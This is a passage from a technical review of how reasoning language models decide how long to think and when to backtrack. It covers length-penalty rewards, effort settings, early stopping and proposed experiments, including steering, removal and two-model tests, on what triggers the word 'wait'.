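where *r* is the basic reward for being right, λ is the size of the bonus for brevity, and the longest and shortest lengths are those of the right traces on the same problem. Suppose *r* is 1, λ is 0.2, and three traces reach the right answer in 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. They earn 1.2, 1.15 and 1. With a plain outcome reward, all three would earn the same and GRPO would learn nothing from them. With the bonus, their rewards differ from the average by +0.08, +0.03 and −0.12, so training finally discourages needless re-checks on problems that the model always solves.

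Because the bonus is relative, the amount that each extra token takes off it varies between problems. If correct traces on an easy problem range from 100 to 200 tokens, the extra 100 tokens lower the bonus by 0.2. If they range from 10,000 to 20,000 on a hard problem, it takes 10,000 extra tokens to lower the bonus by the same amount. Each extra token therefore lowers the bonus 100 times as much on the easy problem, so the pressure to shorten traces is strongest on easy problems. Giving the bonus only to correct answers also removes the incentive to save tokens by guessing.

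Wen and colleagues apply this reward to a separate controller, but many developers train the reasoning model itself to be brief or to adapt the length of its reasoning. Others train it to decide at the start how much to reason. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta describe one method in which the model estimates a token budget before solving a problem, and another that trains it to write the budget before its trace. In the coarsest version, the model only chooses between reasoning and answering directly. In the distilled models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, that choice in effect depended on the opening word and was often a poor one. Wen and colleagues object to all such early decisions because the question alone gives limited evidence of how much reasoning a particular model will need.

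In all of these methods, the developer sets the penalty for length, and the trained model determines how much to write. Training with this penalty favors good control of length, but as with any reward, the model may learn to respond to the type of problem rather than to its own chance of error.

### Who decides when to stop

The stopping rule needs both a price for more reasoning and an estimate of what it would gain. Different parties can supply them.

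| Arrangement | Who sets the price | What decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Nobody, up to the length limit | The model |
| Length penalty in training | The developer | The model |
| Effort setting | The user | The model |
| Fixed token budget | The user | The model, unless it reaches the limit |
| Early stopping with a probe | Whoever chooses the threshold | An outside rule that reads the activations |
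| Cao and colleagues' harness | The developer | An outside rule that reads the model's ratings |
| Wen and colleagues' controller | The developer | Another model that reads the trace |

Effort settings, such as OpenAI's scale from "none" to "max", largely let the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic used to let developers cap the number of thinking tokens, but Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, reports that an adaptive effort setting is replacing the cap on Anthropic's newest models. Laurent adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for visible output, so longer reasoning costs users more.

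Effort settings can greatly change how much a model reasons, or barely change it. In an experiment on how AI agents make choices, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5's "low" setting cost nearly 30 times as much as "minimal", and "medium" about 100 times as much. The ratios are so high partly because "minimal" involves very little reasoning. By contrast, Hu and Wang found that moving two GPT-OSS models from low to high effort hardly changed the length of their traces on arithmetic, and changed it only modestly on longer tasks. The correlation between trace length and human solution times stayed the same.

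Hu and Wang infer that the effort setting is a ceiling on length, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its effort among problems. The second inference is plausible, and a good effort setting should work that way, with the user choosing the overall level of effort and the model judging which problems deserve more. But their experiment is a weak test of this, because if the setting barely changed the traces, the correlation had little chance to change. "Ceiling" may also be the wrong word, because the low, medium and high settings work through what the model learned in training, as Vankov and colleagues note.

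**Early stopping** uses an outside rule to decide when the model stops reasoning. A common version repeatedly prompts the model for a trial answer during the trace and ends the reasoning once confidence in that answer passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues' probe worked similarly, and *Reasoning Theater*'s early-decoded answers suggest that early stopping could cut much of the text on easy questions. However, a fixed threshold can keep a model reasoning after further thought has stopped helping. With a threshold of 0.95, a model whose chance of being right levelled off at 0.90 would continue until it ran out of tokens. People avoid this by lowering the confidence they require over time, and an outside rule could do the same.

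Wen and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to read another model's trace and intervene at the ends of paragraphs. It can let the model continue or tell it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the controller cut the text by 53.3% and raised average accuracy by 4.7 points across seven test sets. Without further training, it also halved the output of Qwen3-14B and raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. With a 32-billion-parameter distilled model, it cut the text by 45.6% on four test sets, with accuracy almost unchanged. The much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse as a controller, by 7.6 points of accuracy, so general ability doesn't seem to be what the job requires.

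The controller has no access to the reasoning model's activations, so the cues it uses to detect that a trace has gone on long enough must be in the text. Those cues must also be similar enough across models for the controller to work on ones it wasn't trained with. A reasoning model could learn to respond to the same cues in its own trace, and so adapt its effort without relying on any self-specific cue.

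## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Errors, hedged wording and halting prose tend to occur together on hard problems, so an experiment has to change one of them while holding the others fixed to show which triggers backtracking. The designs below do this, and researchers have already run parts of them.

All of these experiments need a reliable count of backtracking, and automated counts can be badly wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. Human experts labelled 60 sentences from before and after one model's reinforcement learning, and their labels implied that the share of sentences making a revision had risen from 1.3% to 15.9%. When a language model judged the same sentences, the estimated share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

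### Crossing wording with internal confidence

Suppose a model has just proposed an answer. A researcher rewrites it to sound either confident ("So the group pays 612 euros") or hedged ("Perhaps the group pays 612 euros"), and separately steers the model's activations towards high or low confidence. The researcher then measures how often the model reopens the answer. The rates below are invented.

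| Wording | Internal confidence | Text controls backtracking | Internal confidence controls it | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | High | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hedged | High | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Confident | Low | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Hedged | Low | 40% | 40% | 67% |

The hedge reader is triggered only by the wording, while the signal explanation predicts that only internal confidence matters. The two middle rows can tell these explanations apart because the wording and the confidence don't match there.

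In the mixture, hedging and low confidence act independently on the odds. Hedging raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3 when confidence is high and from 2:3 to 2:1 when it is low. It therefore triples them at either level of confidence, and low confidence multiplies them by six with either wording. An analysis in percentage points would wrongly suggest an interaction, because hedging adds 15 points when confidence is high and 27 when it is low.

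The main confound is that reading the hedge may lower the model's internal confidence. The model could then be backtracking in response to that drop in confidence. The researcher should measure internal confidence after the rewriting and adjust it until it is the same for both wordings.

Cheng and colleagues tested rewording and steering separately, so none of their conditions paired hedged wording with high confidence or confident wording with low confidence. Both interventions affected backtracking, which suggests that wording and confidence both contribute. The experiment also needs a neutral wording for comparison. In Qwen 3, replacing a final proposal with a neutral sentence raised the probability of a backtracking word by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 31.6 for a hedged sentence, so almost a third of the apparent effect of hedging may have come simply from replacing the text.

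### Removing a signal instead of adding to it

Even if this design gave a clear result, steering may produce backtracking by a route the model doesn't normally use. Cheng and colleagues raise this doubt about their own findings. Without steering, they found that activations along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, even in traces that ended in a wrong answer (rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.58). But both could depend on something else.

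Removing the signal is a better test of normal use. For each activation, the researcher computes

new activation = old activation − (*a* − *m*) × *u*

where *u* is the confidence direction scaled to length 1, *a* is how far the old activation lies along it, and *m* is the average of *a* over many proposals. Suppose *a* is 4 at a confident proposal and −2 at a doubtful one, and *m* is 1. Removal sets both to 1, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the proposals. Subtracting 5 from each, as in ordinary steering, would give −1 and −7 and leave the difference intact.

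Suppose the model normally backtracks after 60% of doubtful proposals and 20% of confident ones. If removing the direction brings both rates to about 40%, the model was using it to decide when to backtrack. If the rates stay at 60% and 20%, the model was not relying on that direction, even if steering along it strongly affects backtracking.

Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Erasing Gemma's activations at one position left its verdicts on its own answers unchanged, apparently because another position carried the same signal. Confidence may also involve more than one direction. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on declining to answer, verbalised confidence helped predict which questions models declined, even after accounting for their token probabilities. Researchers therefore have to remove every position and direction that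 might carry the signal, without damaging the model's reasoning in general. Removing random directions of the same kind would show how much damage to expect.

A researcher can also transplant activations, such as by copying them from a confident proposal into a doubtful one. Shih and colleagues transplanted activations in simple language tasks. Transplanting the activation at one layer and every later layer produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for both models. Transplanting it at only the first of those layers had less than 2% of that effect. A test at one layer could therefore miss a signal that the model uses.

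They also checked whether the steering direction mattered. In their Qwen model, three other directions of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one. Experiments on confidence need the same comparison, and they also need to check the sign of the effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added. Adding a direction that accurately detects doubt could therefore make a model backtrack less.

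Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They proved that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. Prompts are countable, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost never moves one point exactly onto another. In experiments on three small models, steered activations were also clearly separated from those of every token they tested.

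The proof is only a limited objection to steering. It shows that steered activations cannot exactly match natural ones, but not how close they can come, and even a tiny, harmless change would fail an exact-match test. Removal would probably fail it too. Removal has the advantage of testing whether behaviour depends on variation that already occurs in the model, whereas a large addition can create a difference that never occurs naturally.

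### Giving two models the same trace

A signal that passes the removal test could still be available to any competent reader of the trace. To look for a cue specific to the model itself, a researcher can give models A and B the same partial trace and let each continue. The researcher also has both models attempt each step many times from scratch to measure each model's error rate on it. The invented figures below assume that A is bad at subtraction and B is bad at base-7 addition.

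| Step just written, correctly | A's error rate | B's error rate | With a self-specific cue, A and B backtrack | With a text cue, A and B backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction with borrowing | 30% | 5% | 40% and 10% | 25% and 25% |
| Addition in base 7 | 5% | 30% | 10% and 40% | 25% and 25% |

The steps have to be correct. If a step contained an error, the better model might notice it and backtrack more, while the weaker one might overlook it. Backtracking would then be lower where a model's own error rate was higher. A correct step has nothing to fix, so a model that backtracks more on its weak subject is probably responding to its own uncertainty.

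The two models should also have different strengths. If one were weaker at everything and backtracked more, it might just have a stronger habit of writing "wait". Models can differ greatly in ways that size doesn't explain. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning into traces and measured how often models recovered. OpenThinker-1.5B recovered far more often than LIMO-32B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

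The main confound is which model wrote the trace. If A wrote it, B may backtrack because the text is less predictable for B. A third model should therefore write the trace, and the researcher should check that it is about equally predictable for A and B.

Several studies have tried parts of this design. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's trace, lets the model continue so that it can recover, and compares its performance with an untouched run. Kou and colleagues came closer to the full crossing by having two checkpoints of one model each continue traces from both. Inserting "Wait," seemed to cause more revisions than inserting "Next,", especially after reinforcement learning, but their main judge detected only 27% of the revisions that humans identified, so they treat the result as exploratory.

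*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ran a similar comparison using explanations instead of backtracking. It tested how well a model's explanation of its answer helps predict what the model will do in other cases, then replaced that explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more with prediction, even when the other model was stronger. This makes it plausible that models have information specific to themselves, but explaining an answer when asked is a different ability from noticing trouble while reasoning.

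### Varying fluency without changing difficulty

To test whether a model backtracks because text is awkward to process, a researcher could give it the same problem and partial trace in an easy and an awkward form, for example by changing the notation or paraphrasing the sentences. The researcher would measure how often the model backtracks and how often it is right when made to answer immediately. If accuracy is the same in both forms but the model backtracks more in the awkward one, it is probably using fluency as a cue. A model that tracks its chance of error directly should backtrack equally often in both.

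If a model writes "wait" more often on awkward text, that alone doesn't separate the signal and pattern explanations, because a model that only copies human patterns would also do this where people find the text awkward. Researchers need forms that are easy for the model and awkward for people, or the reverse. The source code of a typeset formula is a good candidate, since models have seen a lot of it and most people find it hard to read. If a model backtracks less on such code than on a plain but unusual wording that people find easy, it is not just predicting human hesitation.

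However, it is hard to reword a problem without changing its difficulty for the model. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that rephrasing a problem without changing its meaning made 38.1% of correct answers wrong when the model's confidence was low, and 18.5% even when it was high. In *TEMPER* (2026), adding emotional language to maths problems lowered accuracy, but making them wordier by a similar amount did not. A rewording may therefore produce more "waits" because it first caused more errors.

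*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) comes closest to this design, although it measured the length of the later reasoning rather than backtracking. Paraphrasing a model's earlier reasoning at about the same length changed the length of what followed by a median of only 0.7%. But success fell from 68 to 59 of 69 cases, so the paraphrases had also made the task harder. Turning telegraphic notes into full sentences barely changed success, from 58 to 56 of 60, and shortened the later reasoning by 4.7%, well within the range expected by chance. This is slight evidence against a strong effect of fluency, but a measure of total length could easily miss a modest effect on backtracking.

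Experiments that vary fluency should also vary how well each sentence reads separately from whether each step follows from another. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) used token probabilities to choose the best of several reasoning traces. Shuffling the sentences in the traces did little harm to these choices, and paraphrasing made almost no difference on a set of maths problems. Token probabilities seem to reflect how well each sentence reads much more than whether the steps follow. A model that relied on them might backtrack at an odd phrase and miss an invalid inference that reads smoothly.

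### Training "wait" from three starting points

Experiments on finished models can't show how a trigger arose, but a researcher could train small models from scratch and control where "wait" appears in their training traces. One group would learn from traces with "wait" at random places, another with "wait" after real errors, and a third with "wait" after hedging words. All three groups would then get the same reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. At regular intervals, the researcher would test each model on partial traces containing an error without a hedge, a hedge without an error, both, or neither.

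| Place of "wait" in the example traces | Trigger after imitation | If reward links "wait" to errors | If reward only strengthens the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None in particular | Errors | None in particular |
| After real errors | Errors | Errors | Errors |
| After hedging words | Hedging words | Errors | Hedging words |

If all three groups end up backtracking after errors, reward can teach a model to write "wait" after errors, whatever it originally copied. If the groups stay different, the origin of the habit still determines what triggers it. The trained models would then need the two-model test, because the errors they respond to could be ones that any reader can see.

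Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) trained a small model first on random exploratory traces that contained backtracking, then on traces of an efficient search. This shows that training can start from random backtracking, though both stages used imitation. *SkillFactory* (2025) resembles the group with real errors. It has a model write four reflections on each of its attempts, keeps only the reflections with the correct verdict, and joins them with the attempts into traces for training before reinforcement learning.

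In the most informative experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces in which sentences began with "Wait,", so the word probably carried little information about errors. The fine-tuned model wrote "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in about three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Kou and colleagues had predicted the word would become more common. A tight length limit may have penalised long traces, but "wait" also almost disappeared when they raised the limit.

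Reward did not preserve an empty habit here, which is evidence against the idea that training reinforces whatever words happen to be present. It also poses a problem for the experiment, because the model could stop saying "wait" before it learns when to say it. The experiment should therefore use a task where first attempts often fail and re-checking often corrects them, such as the number puzzle Countdown.

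The same researchers found a very different outcome in OLMo-3, whose base model already wrote "wait". To measure what the word signalled, they gave each checkpoint correct partial solutions and copies with one arithmetic error. They then calculated

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often "wait" follows an error, the false-alarm rate is how often it follows a correct step, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the word doesn't distinguish errors from correct steps.

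| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a correct step | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

After reinforcement learning, "wait" was a better sign of an error, even though the word also became more common after correct steps. The researchers had again predicted otherwise, expecting frequent use to weaken the link. The result comes from a single training run. Because the inserted errors are visible in the text, it supports a link between "wait" and errors, but not between "wait" and the model's own uncertainty.

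This test could also track a trigger over time. *OPD-Aha* (2026) did something similar while training a model to reason about images with guidance from a teacher. Reflection words first became more probable everywhere, but later most of the increase remained only just before a reflection. The model seems to have learned the vocabulary before the timing. However, the points before reflections might also share features of wording, so the three groups of models would still be needed to identify the trigger.

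### Taking away the old cues

Researchers could also test a trained model on unfamiliar tasks in which its old cues are missing or reversed. For example, they could invent an arithmetic with new symbols and supply partial solutions in which "perhaps" marks checked results and "clearly" marks guesses. They would then measure whether the model still backtracks more when its own error rate is higher. If the signal explanation is right, it should, at least roughly. If the pattern explanation is right, backtracking should become rare without the cues, or follow "perhaps" even though that word now marks the safest results.

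Kou and colleagues' data include an unplanned version of the missing-cue test. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on grade-school maths, but only 0.2 times on science questions whose prompt included five solved examples. A model distilled from R1 still wrote it 4.1 times with the same prompt. OLMo-3 probably imitated the style of the examples, which would mean that a prompt's format can almost eliminate the word. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that a trace's opening word can have a similar effect, so experiments on transfer should keep the opening word fixed. But a model may still backtrack without writing "wait", as *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* found in a model whose intermediate steps contain no words.

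Failure to transfer is hard to interpret. Trace length in Palod and colleagues' model stopped following difficulty when the mazes changed, but a real error signal could also fail on unfamiliar tasks, as with the correctness probe that worked on maths but barely beat chance on logic puzzles. The researcher should therefore first check whether the model's activations still separate right from wrong answers on the new task. The failure counts against the signal explanation only if they do and backtracking does not follow the difference.

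### Combinations that would count against each explanation

Removing a signal and giving two models the same trace are the most useful experiments to combine, because each covers a weakness of the other. Removing a signal shows whether the model uses it, but the signal could still be the copyist's estimate of human doubt. Giving two models the same trace shows whether backtracking follows each model's own competence, but doesn't identify which signal inside the model is responsible.

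| Removing the signal evens out backtracking | Backtracking follows each model's own errors | What the results count against |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pattern explanation |
| Yes | No | The claim that the signal is specific to the model, since a copyist or any careful reader could have it |
| No | Yes | The pattern explanation, and the claim that this particular signal is responsible |
| No | No | The signal explanation |

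The pattern explanation would be hard to defend if the top row held and backtracking kept following the model's own errors on tasks with reversed cues. Defending it would require finding a surface feature that two models respond to differently in the same text and that happens to match each model's mistakes.

The signal explanation would be weakest if the results matched the bottom row, only the wording mattered in the crossed experiment, and backtracking in the transfer test followed "perhaps" even though the activations still separated right from wrong answers. The model would then have the information it needed but would backtrack in response to something else.

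The training experiment is less likely to refute either explanation, because both allow reward to create the habit. It could still show that one of them is unnecessary for a given model. If "wait" stayed tied to hedging words throughout training, even on a task where errors without hedges were common and heavily penalized, there would be no reason to think that model had a signal.
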